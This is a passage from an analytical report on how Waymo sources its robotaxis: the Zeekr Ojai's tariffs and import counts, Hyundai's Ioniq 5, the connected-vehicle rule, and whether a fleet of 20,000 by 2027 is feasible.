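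### Partnerships that produced no taxi fleet

Some of Waymo's other agreements led to no deliveries. In June 2019, Renault and Nissan agreed to explore driverless services with Waymo in France and Japan, with exclusive rights for an initial period. The agreement never led to a service that passengers could use.

A year after the Renault-Nissan agreement, Volvo Cars made Waymo its exclusive partner worldwide for Level 4 automation. The companies planned to start with a new electric vehicle for taxi services, but Waymo never added a Volvo robotaxi to its fleet. The agreement may have indirectly helped Waymo work with Zeekr, since Volvo and Zeekr both belong to Geely.

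Fiat Chrysler's plans with Waymo also went beyond taxis. In May 2018 the companies began discussing a car with Waymo's technology that private buyers could own. Korosec noted that the talks were at an early stage, but no such car has gone on sale. In 2023, according to Jalopnik, Waymo still intended to use Stellantis's Ram ProMaster vans to test delivering goods.

By the summer of 2026, Waymo's website listed only Hyundai and Jaguar as automotive partners. The list is not a reliable guide to which partnerships are active, because it omits Zeekr, whose vans were already carrying Waymo's passengers.

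### How far the record applies to Toyota

An announcement of a planned car purchase is most informative when it gives a minimum quantity, a delivery period and some indication of who pays if the buyer takes fewer cars. The 2018 releases gave large numbers but almost none of these details, and there is no number at all for the bZ4X. The same details matter for a reported figure such as S&P Global's 50,000 Ioniq 5s by 2028. The I-PACE shows that it also matters how long the carmaker intends to keep building the model for its other customers.

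Waymo may, however, take a larger share of the cars it announces this time than the 1% or 20% it took before. In 2018 it was reserving cars for a business that did not yet exist. It now has a large paid service, and it met its most recent plan for the I-PACE about half a year early. That plan was easier to meet because Jaguar had already delivered the cars and Waymo only had to equip them, but it shows that Waymo can now add a couple of thousand cars to its service in a year. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, estimated its fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 in October and presented the supply of vehicles as something its expansion depends on.

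That change matters most for cars in American cities, where Waymo already has permits, depots and passengers. The Toyota will start in Japan, where Waymo has yet to carry a paying passenger. Waymo's driving system is far more proven than the one it had in Phoenix in 2018, but the number of Toyotas it can use will again depend on how soon it can open a driverless service in Tokyo and how quickly that service grows.

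## Where do the Ojai and the Ioniq 5 come from, and what do they cost?

The Ojai and the Ioniq 5 will replace the Jaguar I-PACE in American cities. Zeekr builds the Ojai in China, and Waymo imports it under a tariff that more than doubles its price. Hyundai builds the Ioniq 5 in Georgia. Waymo has to rely on these two models for most of its growth until Toyota starts deliveries, and possibly for longer, since neither Toyota nor Waymo has said that the bZ4X will go to the United States.

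### From the Zeekr agreement to paying passengers

Waymo and Geely, Zeekr's parent company, announced their partnership in December 2021. Waymo (2021) said it would fit its own driving system to a version of a new electric Zeekr "designed in Sweden specially for autonomous ride-hailing", for use in the United States. Zeekr announced on 28 December that it would manufacture the cars, according to MarkLines' *Waymo and Zeekr to collaborate on fully autonomous ride-hailing EV*. Engineers at CEVT, a Geely centre in Gothenburg, developed the van (Newmobility.news, *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco*, 2026).

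People began to spot the vans in California in 2024. Waymo declined to say how many it had imported, according to an August 2024 Verge article reproduced on the site techyes. In May 2025 Waymo still called the van the Zeekr RT and expected to start fitting it with the sixth-generation system that year.

Its first public riders were in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, after Waymo's announcement of 28 May 2026. Bloomberg News noted that these cities have favourable weather and traffic conditions that Waymo knows well. Waymo had recently suspended service in several cities after some of its cars drove onto flooded roads, which gave it a reason to be careful.

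The early rides were free. Waymo said in *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) that this was because it was collecting feedback, while Newmobility.news writes that Waymo did not yet have permission to charge for rides in the new vehicle. Waymo did lack that permission in California, but this can't be the whole explanation, because rides were also free in Phoenix, where California's regulators have no authority. A Waymo spokesperson told ABC15, a Phoenix television station, that the company had used the early riders' comments to refine the service.

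On 14 August, California's Public Utilities Commission approved paid driverless rides in the Ojai and allowed Waymo to extend its commercial service across parts of 18 counties. Five days later, Waymo opened the van to all its customers in the three cities. They couldn't yet request an Ojai, but the app might send them one. Electrek's *You can now ride a Chinese EV in the US* reports that Waymo will eventually let customers choose between the Ojai and the I-PACE.

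When Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in three US markets, it had only about 300 of them in commercial service, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). That was less than a tenth of its robotaxis. Waymo planned to add Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego next.

### What kind of vehicle the Ojai is

The Ojai is a four-seat electric van with a flat floor, a low step and wide sliding doors on both sides. Passengers use three large screens to follow the route and set the temperature and music. The van has braille labels for blind passengers and a handle built into the seat for people who need support getting in or out. Waymo says the sixth-generation system will let it serve snowier cities, but it chose three cities with almost no snow for the van's debut.

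The van's sliding doors don't swing into the path of a passing cyclist, as hinged doors can, and passengers can get out with little room beside the van. The bZ4X appears to have hinged doors.

凤凰网's *关税高达127.5%也划算！谷歌Waymo自动驾驶公司已买3200辆中国汽车* (2026) identifies the Zeekr MIX, a family car on sale in China, as the Ojai's domestic counterpart, and in 2021 Waymo spoke of a "version" of a Zeekr. Newmobility.news's statement that the Ojai was "designed from scratch as a robotaxi" is therefore a little too strong, though the descriptions are compatible if Zeekr developed a roomy electric van and then adapted it closely to Waymo's needs.

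The relationship between the two models affects how likely Zeekr is to stop making the Ojai, as Jaguar did with the I-PACE for reasons unrelated to Waymo. If Zeekr sells a close relative of the Ojai to Chinese families, it has a reason to keep making the parts they share even when Waymo orders few vans. But Waymo then depends partly on how well that car sells in China.

### From Ningbo to Mesa

Zeekr builds the van in Ningbo, a port city south of Shanghai. Electrek notes that it ships with Zeekr's sheet metal, battery and cabin, and lacks only the connectivity equipment and sensors. The customs value also suggests a nearly complete vehicle. According to Carscoops' *Google’s Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet*, import declarations value the van at about $38,000, while its price in China is about $39,000. Popa (2026), in *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown*, writes that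 the bodies travel to Arizona as "stripped shells" to keep the tariff bill down, but that phrase understates how complete they are.

Electrek and Newmobility.news say instead that the equipment is left out because Chinese connectivity technology could break an American rule on connected vehicles. Both reasons are probably right. Importing the car with $25,000 of additional equipment would raise its customs value, and the 127.5% tariff would add almost $32,000. Waymo avoids that cost by fitting its own system in the United States, which it would probably do anyway to comply with the rule.

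The plant that Waymo and Magna share in Mesa, near Phoenix, covers 239,000 square feet (about 22,000 square metres) and employs hundreds of people. Waymo designed it to handle several models, starting with the I-PACE, and intended to add an automated assembly line as volumes grew.

Waymo also shortened the work that follows installation, when staff must validate each car and prepare it for service. Cars for the Phoenix fleet can drive themselves out of the building and pick up a passenger less than 30 minutes later. Cars for other cities can enter service within hours of reaching their depot. This saves time on every car, but it doesn't speed up the installation itself.

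Waymo says the plant will be able to build tens of thousands of robotaxis a year at full capacity, but in May 2026 it was still "scaling" towards that level. The fleet's growth gives a rough idea of the plant's actual output. Waymo had more than 1,500 cars in service in May 2025 and had built about 3,900 with the fifth-generation system a year later, an increase of roughly 200 a month. It will need to build cars several times faster to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, a target reported by Dimauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*.

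### How many vans have arrived

Waymo has not published its import figures. The best count comes from ImportGenius, a company that analyses shipping records, which examined bills of lading for Forbes. Carriers issue these documents to describe a cargo and name its sender. ImportGenius found that more than 3,200 vans had entered through the Port of Los Angeles since 2024, over 2,600 of them in 2026.

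The figure is a minimum, because ImportGenius counted only documents that mention Zeekr or the model's code name, CM1e. The documents don't name Waymo as the recipient, as 凤凰网 notes, but Zeekr has no other known customer in the United States. The count is therefore fairly reliable for arrivals, though much less useful for judging how many robotaxis Waymo has ready.

Far fewer vans were in use, with around 300 carrying passengers in August. Electrek reported that nearly 1,000 were at the Arizona plant, hundreds of them already converted, while AutoTechInsight mentions a sighting of more than 500 there the same month. Even by the higher count, about 1,900 vans are unaccounted for. Some were no doubt in testing, and Waymo may have been storing the rest elsewhere until the plant could take them.

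By October journalists were reporting a larger figure, but it was a forecast, unlike the 3,200. Herger, citing the New York Post, wrote that Waymo planned to have imported 5,100 Zeekrs by the end of 2026. The Indian news site Punjabi Jagran (2026) says only that Waymo may reach that number, and appears to be repeating earlier reports.

The figure of 5,100 vans is believable. Between January and the end of July, 2,600 vans arrived, or about 370 a month, somewhat more than the average of 300 that 凤凰网 gives. To reach 5,100, Waymo would need about 380 a month from August to December, which is nearly the same pace. According to 凤凰网, people in the industry had expected the tariff to limit Waymo to 1,000 vans at most.

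### What an Ojai costs

Neither Waymo nor Zeekr has published a price. The most detailed public estimate, from Forbes as reported by Carscoops, starts from the value on the import declarations.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Declared value of the van | $38,000 |
| Tariff at 127.5% | $48,450 |
| Price after tariff | $86,450 |
| Waymo's hardware and software | about $25,000 |
| Total | about $111,450 |

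The tariff is the largest item, at more than two-fifths of the total. Without it, the van would cost about $63,000. On the 2,600 vans that arrived in the first seven months of 2026, the tariff would come to about $126 million.

When Waymo announced the agreement in 2021, the US tariff on Chinese cars was much lower, at 27.5%. In 2024 the Biden administration raised the rate for Chinese electric cars to 102.5%, combining the ordinary 2.5% duty with a special 100% tariff. In 2025 the Trump administration added 25% on imported cars generally, bringing the total to 127.5%.

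These steps probably explain why press reports give different rates. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) and AutoTechInsight both use 102.5%, which leaves out the 2025 tariff. At that rate the van would cost $76,950 on arrival, $9,500 less. AutoTechInsight and Carscoops both attribute their reports to Forbes, so Forbes may have revised its figure after publication.

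The cost of Waymo's equipment is also uncertain. Electrek puts the hardware at under $20,000, while Carscoops gives about $25,000 for hardware and software together. Software could explain part of the gap, but Waymo doesn't pay for another copy of its own software with each car, so the two figures may come from different estimates.

Herger gives a range of $98,000 to $115,000 for a complete Ojai without explaining where it comes from. Different combinations of the published figures produce almost the same range. With the 102.5% tariff and $20,000 of equipment, the total is about $97,000. With the Chinese retail price of $39,000, the 127.5% tariff and $25,000 of equipment, it is nearly $114,000. Herger's range may reflect disagreement about the tariff and the equipment more than real differences between vans.

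Morgan Stanley's estimate of $125,000 for a finished Ojai, which Popa reports, is about $13,500 above the total in the table. The table's total, calculated from customs data, leaves out shipping from China, the wages of the people in Mesa and a share of the plant's cost. Those could easily add up to the difference, though Popa gives no breakdown. The bank's figure is probably the better guide to the full cost of putting one more Ojai on the road.

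The usual comparison is with the I-PACE, which Carscoops says costs Waymo an estimated $200,000 or more. Jaguar sold the car to private buyers in the United States from about $70,000, so most of the estimate must be equipment and labour. The fifth-generation system has many more sensors than the sixth, and workers had to add it to a luxury SUV designed for a human driver. Waymo has not confirmed the $200,000, which may be more accurate for early cars than for the last ones, since companies normally learn to do such work more cheaply.

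On the figures above, the Ojai costs slightly more than half as much as the I-PACE, though Electrek expects it to cost less than half. A total of $111,450 is 56% of the I-PACE's $200,000, and Morgan Stanley's figure of $125,000 is more than 60%. The saving is still large, at roughly $75,000 to $90,000 per car.

The tariff is also more manageable when spread over a robotaxi's working life. In August Waymo's cars averaged about 18 paid trips a day each. A van that kept this up for five years would make almost 33,000 trips, so the $48,450 tariff would come to about $1.50 per trip. The five years are an assumption, and a van that sits parked for its first months brings in no fares during that time to offset the tariff.

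The lack of an alternative probably explains Waymo's decision to go ahead with Zeekr's Ojai better than cost alone. Jaguar had stopped making the I-PACE and Hyundai was not due to deliver in quantity until late 2026, so for most of that year the Ojai was the only new car Waymo could buy for its passengers. Newmobility.news argues that dropping the Ojai might have been even more expensive, because Waymo had engineered its sixth-generation hardware around it, but that argument is weaker now that the same system is going into a Hyundai.

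### What the connected-vehicle rule forbids

Tariffs make Chinese cars expensive in the US, and a separate rule can keep them out altogether. The US Commerce Department issued the rule in January 2025 because it feared that China or Russia could collect data through connected cars or interfere with them remotely.

The rule covers the hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, for example by mobile network, satellite, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. It also covers automated-driving software, which drives the car at Level 3 or above. Starting with model year 2027, companies may not import or sell passenger cars with either kind of software from suppliers under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The ban on communications hardware from these suppliers starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year.

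Another provision bars manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control from selling new connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if the technology in the cars comes from somewhere else. Replacing a Chinese modem with an American one would therefore not be enough to let a Geely company such as Zeekr sell complete connected cars there.

The Ojai can most likely enter the United States because it is not yet a connected car when it crosses the border. Zeekr supplies a van without connectivity or automated-driving technology, and Waymo, an American company, adds its own in Arizona. The restrictions don't cover batteries, motors, bodywork or the ordinary software that controls the brakes. The first vans also predate the software ban, which starts with model year 2027. A crash report that Waymo filed with the California DMV (2026) lists a Zeekr CM1e of model year 2025. Later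 vans won't have that advantage, so their entry will depend entirely on arriving without the restricted technology.

Only the rule's software ban and its provision on carmakers start with model year 2027, and the rule doesn't cover ordinary driver assistance. Some press accounts are misleading on these points. Electrek, for example, describes the rule as a ban on Chinese connectivity and driver-assistance technology, both hardware and software, that takes effect for 2027.

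凤凰网 makes a larger error when it reports that the rule exempts contracts signed before 2030, and that the Ojai is legal because Waymo and Geely have worked together since 2021. There is no such exemption. The deadlines depend on a car's model year or a part's import date, not on when a contract was signed. The year 2030 probably comes from the deadline for communications hardware. The mistake would seriously mislead anyone assessing Waymo's supply, because an exemption for old contracts would protect the Ojai for years, whatever Zeekr put in it.

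The Commerce Department can also authorise individual transactions that the rule would otherwise forbid. Electrek and Newmobility.news both say the Ojai was allowed in because of the equipment it lacks, and neither mentions special permission.

### Attempts to close the route

In May 2024, before the rule existed, Fortune (2024) described a bill on Chinese connected cars from Elissa Slotkin, then a Democratic member of the House of Representatives. It would have required a formal national security review of such cars and confirmed the Commerce Department's power to ban them. Fortune said the bill could affect Waymo because of its work with Zeekr.

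A stricter proposal, the Connected Vehicle Security Act, reached the Senate in 2026. It would put the restrictions into law, so that a later administration could not undo them by rewriting a regulation. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reported in July that senators disagreed about how much the bill should cover. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate's commerce committee, warned that it needed substantial revision before it could become law.

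*US Senators push for permanent ban on Chinese vehicles* (Vimal, 2026) describes an attempt to get the ban through the Senate in late September. Bernie Moreno, a Republican and one of the ban's two main backers, planned to use a fast-track procedure. On 30 September, congressional aides said the two senators would wait until the Senate returned from recess in November, according to AsiaOne's *Senators will try to win approval of permanent Chinese car ban* (2026).

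The disagreement over the ban's scope is the part of the debate that matters most to Waymo, because the final wording would determine how the ban affects the Ojai. If Congress applied the ban to the van as it arrives at the port, Waymo could argue, as it can now, that the vehicle it imports isn't connected to anything. If Congress instead considered the finished robotaxi, or who built its body, the van would count as a Chinese-made connected vehicle and that argument would fail.

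This risk might also explain why Waymo has imported vans much faster than it has put them into service. It stockpiled I-PACEs before Jaguar ended production, and an American ban on new imports could likewise end the supply of Ojais. Waymo has not given this as a reason, and a delay at the Mesa plant would also create a backlog of unfinished vans.

Waymo has told its critics that the technology that matters is American. In 2024, according to the article on techyes, it insisted that none of the software that drives its cars comes from China. In *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?*, a November opinion piece for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Fix (2026) asks who is checking that claim and wants regulators to explain why they treat Waymo differently from Polestar, a Swedish electric-car brand that Geely and its founder control.

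There is a reasonable legal basis for treating Polestar and Zeekr differently. Polestar wants to sell complete connected cars under its own name, which the provision on Chinese-controlled carmakers restricts from model year 2027. Zeekr supplies Waymo with an unconnected van and sells nothing to the public.

Fix's question about checking is harder to dismiss. Waymo's reply covers the driving software, but the van also contains Zeekr's electronics for the battery, motors and brakes, which exchange commands with Waymo's computers. A hidden function in one of those parts would be difficult to exploit without an outside connection, and Waymo controls the only one. Waymo also has an obvious reason to search the van for weaknesses before it carries passengers, but the public mostly has to rely on the company's account of how thorough that search was.

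### Hyundai's Ioniq 5

Waymo and Hyundai announced their partnership in October 2024, after the US had raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars. The Ioniq 5 is an electric crossover that Hyundai also sells to private buyers. Hyundai builds Waymo's version at its plant near Savannah, Georgia, so the car avoids the Ojai's two political problems, the import tariff and a Chinese manufacturer.

In September 2026 Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said in San Jose that the company would make "tens of thousands" of cars for Waymo. Hyundai had not given a number for almost two years, and neither had Waymo, according to an article on the Chinese financial site JRJ. Published accounts of the speech include no delivery period or minimum quantity. The large round numbers for the Pacifica and the I-PACE in 2018 also came without them.

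Hyundai has stronger reasons than Jaguar had to want Waymo's business. With the federal tax credit for electric cars gone, Americans have been buying fewer of them than carmakers expected, and Hyundai has changed its Georgia plant to make more hybrids. Robotaxis can help use the plant's remaining capacity for electric cars. Muñoz said Hyundai had chosen to "make the most out of our assets", while competitors had written off their investments.

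Muñoz also said that building robotaxis was already profitable, although Hyundai had not yet begun commercial deliveries to Waymo. The profit may have come from test cars and from Ioniq 5s for Motional, Hyundai's self-driving subsidiary, or he may have meant the terms of the contracts.

Muñoz says other developers are interested too. If they buy similar cars, Hyundai can spread the cost of the backup steering, brakes and doors over more vehicles, and would have less reason to stop making them if Waymo ordered fewer. But Hyundai also competes with Waymo through Motional, which began a pilot robotaxi service with Uber in Las Vegas in March 2026, using the Ioniq 5. Las Vegas is also one of the next cities where Waymo plans to use the Ojai.

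Deliveries of the Ioniq 5 began around the start of October. Hyundai had told investors to expect them from the fourth quarter, and on 1 October Muñoz told the Korean news site iNews24 that they had begun "this quarter". That was the first day of the quarter, so he meant either that they had just begun or, loosely, that they had begun in the previous few weeks. Popa describes these cars as the first Ioniq 5s not meant purely for testing. Later that month, Herger wrote that people had seen very few of them on the road.

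#### Where Waymo's system goes in

Reports differ on where the Ioniq 5 is fitted with Waymo's system. Popa writes that Hyundai builds the car with redundant steering and braking, and that the sixth-generation system is installed at a plant in Arizona. The article on JRJ says that the cars will arrive with the modifications for Waymo's system already complete and calls this factory integration, which could mean that the sensors and computers are installed at the factory in Savannah.

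The two accounts are consistent if Hyundai prepares the car for the system and Waymo then installs the system itself. The original agreement supports this, since the features Hyundai promised in it, such as power doors, are part of the base vehicle. It would also explain the investment in the Mesa plant, which Waymo designed to handle more than one model. The Ioniq 5 therefore probably follows the same route as the Ojai from Mesa onwards, but needs less work. Toyota plans to go further than Hyundai by installing Waymo's hardware in its own plant.

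#### What an Ioniq 5 might cost

There is even less information on the price. The only figure comes from a report by the Chinese publication Gasgoo about talks on 50,000 Ioniq 5s, which The Verge summarised. The summary, reproduced in techyes' *Is Waymo getting ready to buy 50,000 Hyundai Ioniq 5s?*, values the deal at around $2.5 billion, "assuming $50,000 per vehicle". It isn't clear whether this assumed price includes the backup systems and power doors. The Verge was cautious about the 50,000 figure, pointing out that Waymo planned to add only 2,000 vehicles in 2026.

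If an Ioniq 5 costs Waymo roughly $50,000, it is cheaper than the Ojai in the United States. The Ojai costs $12,000 less before the tariff and about $36,000 more after it. Popa calls the Ojai Waymo's cheaper robotaxi, but on these figures that would be true only if the tariff fell below about 32%. With $25,000 of Waymo's equipment, an Ioniq 5 would cost about $75,000 before labour and transport, compared with about $111,000 for an Ojai.

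The Ojai may still earn back some of the difference. Its cabin is roomier and easier to get into, and Bloomberg News reports that Waymo expects a purpose-built vehicle to improve its finances. Waymo plans to use both the Ojai and the Ioniq 5. Early in 2026, a Waymo representative told InsideEVs that Hyundais and Zeekrs would gradually outnumber Jaguars, and that some cities might have all three.

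### The four cars side by side

The costs in the last row are outside estimates, and the one for the Ioniq 5 covers only the base vehicle.

| | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai | Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Toyota bZ4X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Jaguar Land Rover | Zeekr (Geely) | Hyundai | Toyota |
| Factory | Magna Steyr, Graz, Austria | Ningbo, China | Near Savannah, Georgia | Takaoka, Toyota City, Japan |
| Place of integration | Mesa, Arizona, for recent cars | Mesa, Arizona | Probably Mesa, Arizona | Takaoka |
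| Waymo Driver | Fifth generation | Sixth generation | Sixth generation | Not public, probably sixth |
| Status | In service, but out of production since December 2024 | First public riders in May 2026, open to all in three cities since August | First deliveries for commercial use around October 2026 | Testing to begin in 2027 |
| Markets | US cities, with tests in London and Tokyo | San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, with Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego to follow | United States, cities not public | Japan first, then the UK and other markets |
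| Estimated cost | $200,000 or more | $98,000 to $125,000 | About $50,000 before Waymo's equipment | Not public |

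## Can Waymo reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027?

On 19 October 2026, Dimauro reported for the news site Semafor that Waymo planned to expand its fleet from about 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027, partly with money it had just borrowed. The plan includes a goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, a Reuters summary of the article. Semafor attributed the figures to people familiar with the matter. Waymo did not immediately reply to Reuters, and it does not appear to have confirmed either goal since.

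Waymo could probably get 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 if Hyundai increases its deliveries quickly. It is much less likely to have that many in service, because it would need far more depots and staff, and about five times as many rides, within fourteen months.

The figure of 4,000 almost certainly counts only cars in operation. By August Waymo had about 3,700 I-PACEs and had imported more than 3,200 Ojais, so a count of every car it owned would have been nearly 7,000. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a breakdown by city that Bloomberg published in September, with more than 1,200 robotaxis in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The minimums for ten cities add up to 3,600, and four others had "dozens" each.

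If Waymo measures its goals the same way, it needs 8,000 and then 20,000 cars in operation. A looser count that included vans parked at the plant in Arizona would make the first goal easy to reach, but it would be a poor measure of the taxi service's size.

### How fast the fleet would have to grow

When Dimauro's article appeared, just over ten weeks of 2026 remained. Waymo would have to add about 1,650 cars a month to add 4,000 in that time. The goal for 2027 requires another 12,000, or 1,000 a month, not counting replacements for cars that Waymo retires or loses in crashes.

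Waymo has never come close to these rates. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Scaling Up With US Manufacturing, Uber* (2025) put the fleet at 1,500 in May 2025. It grew to 4,000 by October 2026, an average of about 150 cars a month over seventeen months.

| | Cars per month |
|---|---|
| Growth of the fleet, May 2025 to October 2026 | About 150 |
| Ojai imports, January to July 2026 | About 370 |
| Growth needed from 19 October to the end of 2026 | About 1,650 |
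| Growth needed during 2027 | 1,000, plus replacements |
| Mesa plant at full capacity, if that is 20,000 a year | About 1,670 |

Waymo could grow faster than it has in the past. For most of those seventeen months, it was using up a stock of I-PACEs that it could not replenish, and it was opening most of its cities for the first time. It now has two models in production and customers in 15 American cities. But to meet its goal for 2026, it would still have to grow eleven times as fast as before, starting almost immediately.

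Waymo says it is working towards a capacity of "tens of thousands" of cars a year at its Mesa plant. The last row of the table uses the lowest number that could reasonably fit that description. Even then, the plant could fit out enough cars for the 2027 goal while running at 60% of its capacity. The 2026 goal would have needed nearly all of that capacity, unless Waymo already had many finished cars in stock.

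The number of replacement cars Waymo needs depends mainly on how many I-PACEs it retires. If it retired all 3,700 during 2027, it would need another 310 cars a month. It probably won't retire them all, because it equipped more than half of them after May 2025 and would be discarding fairly new sensors and computers. If it retired a quarter of them, it would need about 80 more cars a month.

### The Ojai for 2026, Hyundai for 2027

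The first goal depends almost entirely on the Ojai. Waymo plans to have imported 5,100 of the vans by the end of 2026, according to the New York Post report that Herger cites. With the I-PACEs, that makes 8,800 vehicles, so Waymo can reach 8,000 without any Hyundais or Toyotas.

The margin is smaller than it looks. Waymo would need 4,300 Ojais in service alongside its 3,700 I-PACEs. At the pace of imports the plan requires, about that many Ojais would have arrived by the end of October. Waymo would have to fit out every one, send it to its city and have it carrying passengers by New Year, with none held back for testing or repairs.

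The Ojai alone will not bring Waymo to 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 if imports continue at about 370 a month. At that rate, about 4,400 more vans will arrive during the year. Added to the 8,800, they would bring the total to about 13,200, which is 6,800 short, even if Waymo retires no I-PACEs and puts every van into service.

Hyundai would have to supply nearly all of those, at an average of roughly 570 a month. AutoTechInsight (2026) reported in February that Hyundai was planning to supply 50,000 Ioniq 5s by 2028. If that meant by the end of 2028, and deliveries had begun at an even rate in October 2026, Waymo would receive about 1,850 a month, more than three times the rate required.

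However, neither company has confirmed the 50,000, and carmakers rarely produce at a steady rate from the start. The Ioniq 5 also has to finish its tests with a specialist on board before it can count as a robotaxi. If Waymo approves it for driverless service in the spring, the company would have about nine months to make up the difference with Hyundai's cars, and the required rate would rise to around 750 a month.

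If Hyundai starts slowly, Waymo could make up the difference with more Ojais, but it would have to import about two and a half times as many as in 2026. That would make it even more dependent on a van that Congress may ban.

The Toyota can contribute very little by the end of 2027, because the companies plan to spend that year testing and validating it in Japan. Waymo plans for around 100 vehicles in Tokyo. Even if all of them were Toyotas, they would be less than 1% of the 12,000 cars Waymo wants to add that year.

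### From the port to the first passenger

Before an imported van becomes a robotaxi, Waymo has to fit it out, approve it and send it to a city with room for it. In August 2026, the number of vans differed greatly from stage to stage.

| Stage | Ojais |
|---|---|
| Imported since 2024 | More than 3,200 |
| At the Mesa plant, without Waymo's system | 269 |
| At the Mesa plant, fitted out | 684 |
| In the commercial fleet | About 300 |

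The two figures for Mesa come from a Reddit user, jjricks_, who photographs the site from the air every month and counts the cars. Alvarez (2026), in *953 Waymo Ojai robotaxis counted at Arizona factory, 684 ready to deploy*, compares the August total with about 500 in early June and sees signs of a steep increase in the factory's output. The photographs don't establish this, because the number of cars on a lot rises whenever more arrive than leave. At the rate of imports at the time, some 740 vans would have reached the United States in those two months, so the lot could have filled up even if the plant had been working slowly.

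The number of finished vans is more informative. More than twice as many stood at the factory as were working in the commercial fleet, so something other than a shortage of cars limited Waymo's service that month. Electrek describes these vans as capacity that Waymo was stockpiling. An aerial photograph can show that a van has its sensors, but not whether Waymo has finished checking it.

The delay is probably due in part to Waymo not yet having permission to charge for rides. Alvarez's article appeared on 13 August, a day before California approved paid driverless rides in the Ojai. Until then, Waymo had little reason to send hundreds of the vans to San Francisco and Los Angeles, because it had to carry their passengers for free.

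By October many more vans had reached San Francisco. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 102 Ojai vans and 98 Jaguar I-PACEs at a single depot, the first time the vans had outnumbered the Jaguars there. The count shows that Waymo was moving the vans out of Arizona. It is weaker evidence of how many were carrying passengers, because Herger filmed in mid-afternoon and could count only parked cars. Other I-PACEs may have been out carrying passengers.

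To reach 8,000, Waymo also had to speed up at Mesa. By August it had fitted out about 1,000 of the vans, counting those in the commercial fleet and on the lot. It needed 4,300 by the end of the year, or about 730 more a month from mid-August. It had previously equipped about 200 I-PACEs a month. The work should be quicker now because the newer system has fewer sensors and the van has space for them, but the plant is unlikely to become more than three times as productive within a few weeks. The end of 2026 is therefore probably too early for 8,000 cars in service, and the first half of 2027 looks more realistic.

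### Waymo's money

Waymo has enough money for the cars. On 8 October it announced a $5 billion loan, its first debt. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* that the investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street led the lending and ten other institutions took part. Waymo said it would use the money to expand its service in the United States and abroad.

Morgan Stanley estimates that a finished Ojai costs $125,000. At that price, 16,000 more cars would cost $2 billion, or two-fifths of the loan. Waymo had also raised $16 billion from investors in February. According to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), that round valued the company at $126 billion and left Alphabet as the majority owner.

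Waymo has to pay for more than cars. In September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, gave rising AI costs as a second reason for the loan, alongside the larger fleet. Waymo still loses money on its operations. Octus' *Waymo seeking up to $3B from private lenders to fuel growth* quotes a source who expected the loan to be among the largest ever for a company with negative EBITDA, meaning one that makes a loss even before interest, tax and the falling value of its assets. Octus then expected a loan of $2 billion to $3 billion. Waymo eventually borrowed at least $2 billion more than that, so lenders were clearly willing.

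The loan is expensive. Its interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate, according to Bloomberg's sources. On $5 billion, that margin alone comes to about $260 million a year, or roughly $10 per paid ride at Waymo's volume in the autumn of 2026. With five times as many rides, it would be about $2 per ride. The loan therefore gives Waymo a strong reason to put its cars to work soon after buying them.

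### Depots, staff and permits

Each new robotaxi needs somewhere to charge, and someone to clean it and plug it in. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California. Bloomberg counted about 2,100 of its robotaxis in San Francisco and Los Angeles, which works out to an average of about 170 miles (270 km) a day for each car. The I-PACE has a realistic range of about 200 miles, so a typical car uses most of a full charge every day.

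Adding 16,000 cars would require 16,000 more charges of that size each day. The San Francisco depot that Herger filmed held about 200 cars, so Waymo would need 80 more depots that big to park all the new cars at once. It can manage with fewer because many cars are on the road at any time, but it would still have to find dozens of sites in crowded cities and connect them to enough electricity. That work is slow, and a carmaker can't do much to speed it up.

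A larger fleet also needs more staff. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, mentions people who vacuum and charge the cars, and remote operators who help when a car gets into trouble. These operators can advise the software but can't drive the car, so Stumpf is mistaken when he says they steer it. In California they helped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or nearly 1,800 times a day, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

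Hubbard found that Waymo's software needed help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. If that rate holds, five times as much driving will require about five times as much help. A fleet of 20,000 would be much easier to run if the software needed help less often.

Permits can delay a launch in a city even when everything else is ready. Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, reported on 21 August that Waymo had received its final approval for San Diego. Waymo opened to the public there on 1 September. The short gap suggests that Waymo had been waiting mainly for the regulator.

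Waymo can also lose access to roads it already serves. It stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Dina notes that federal regulators have been investigating how its cars behave around school buses. A restriction after such an investigation could reduce the number of rides no matter how many cars Waymo had bought.

Waymo's service area is growing quickly, though more slowly than its planned fleet. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes a one-week expansion at the end of October that extended service to Torrance in Los Angeles and La Jolla in San Diego. The expansion added about 15% to the total area in Bloomberg's September breakdown.

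### Are there enough passengers?

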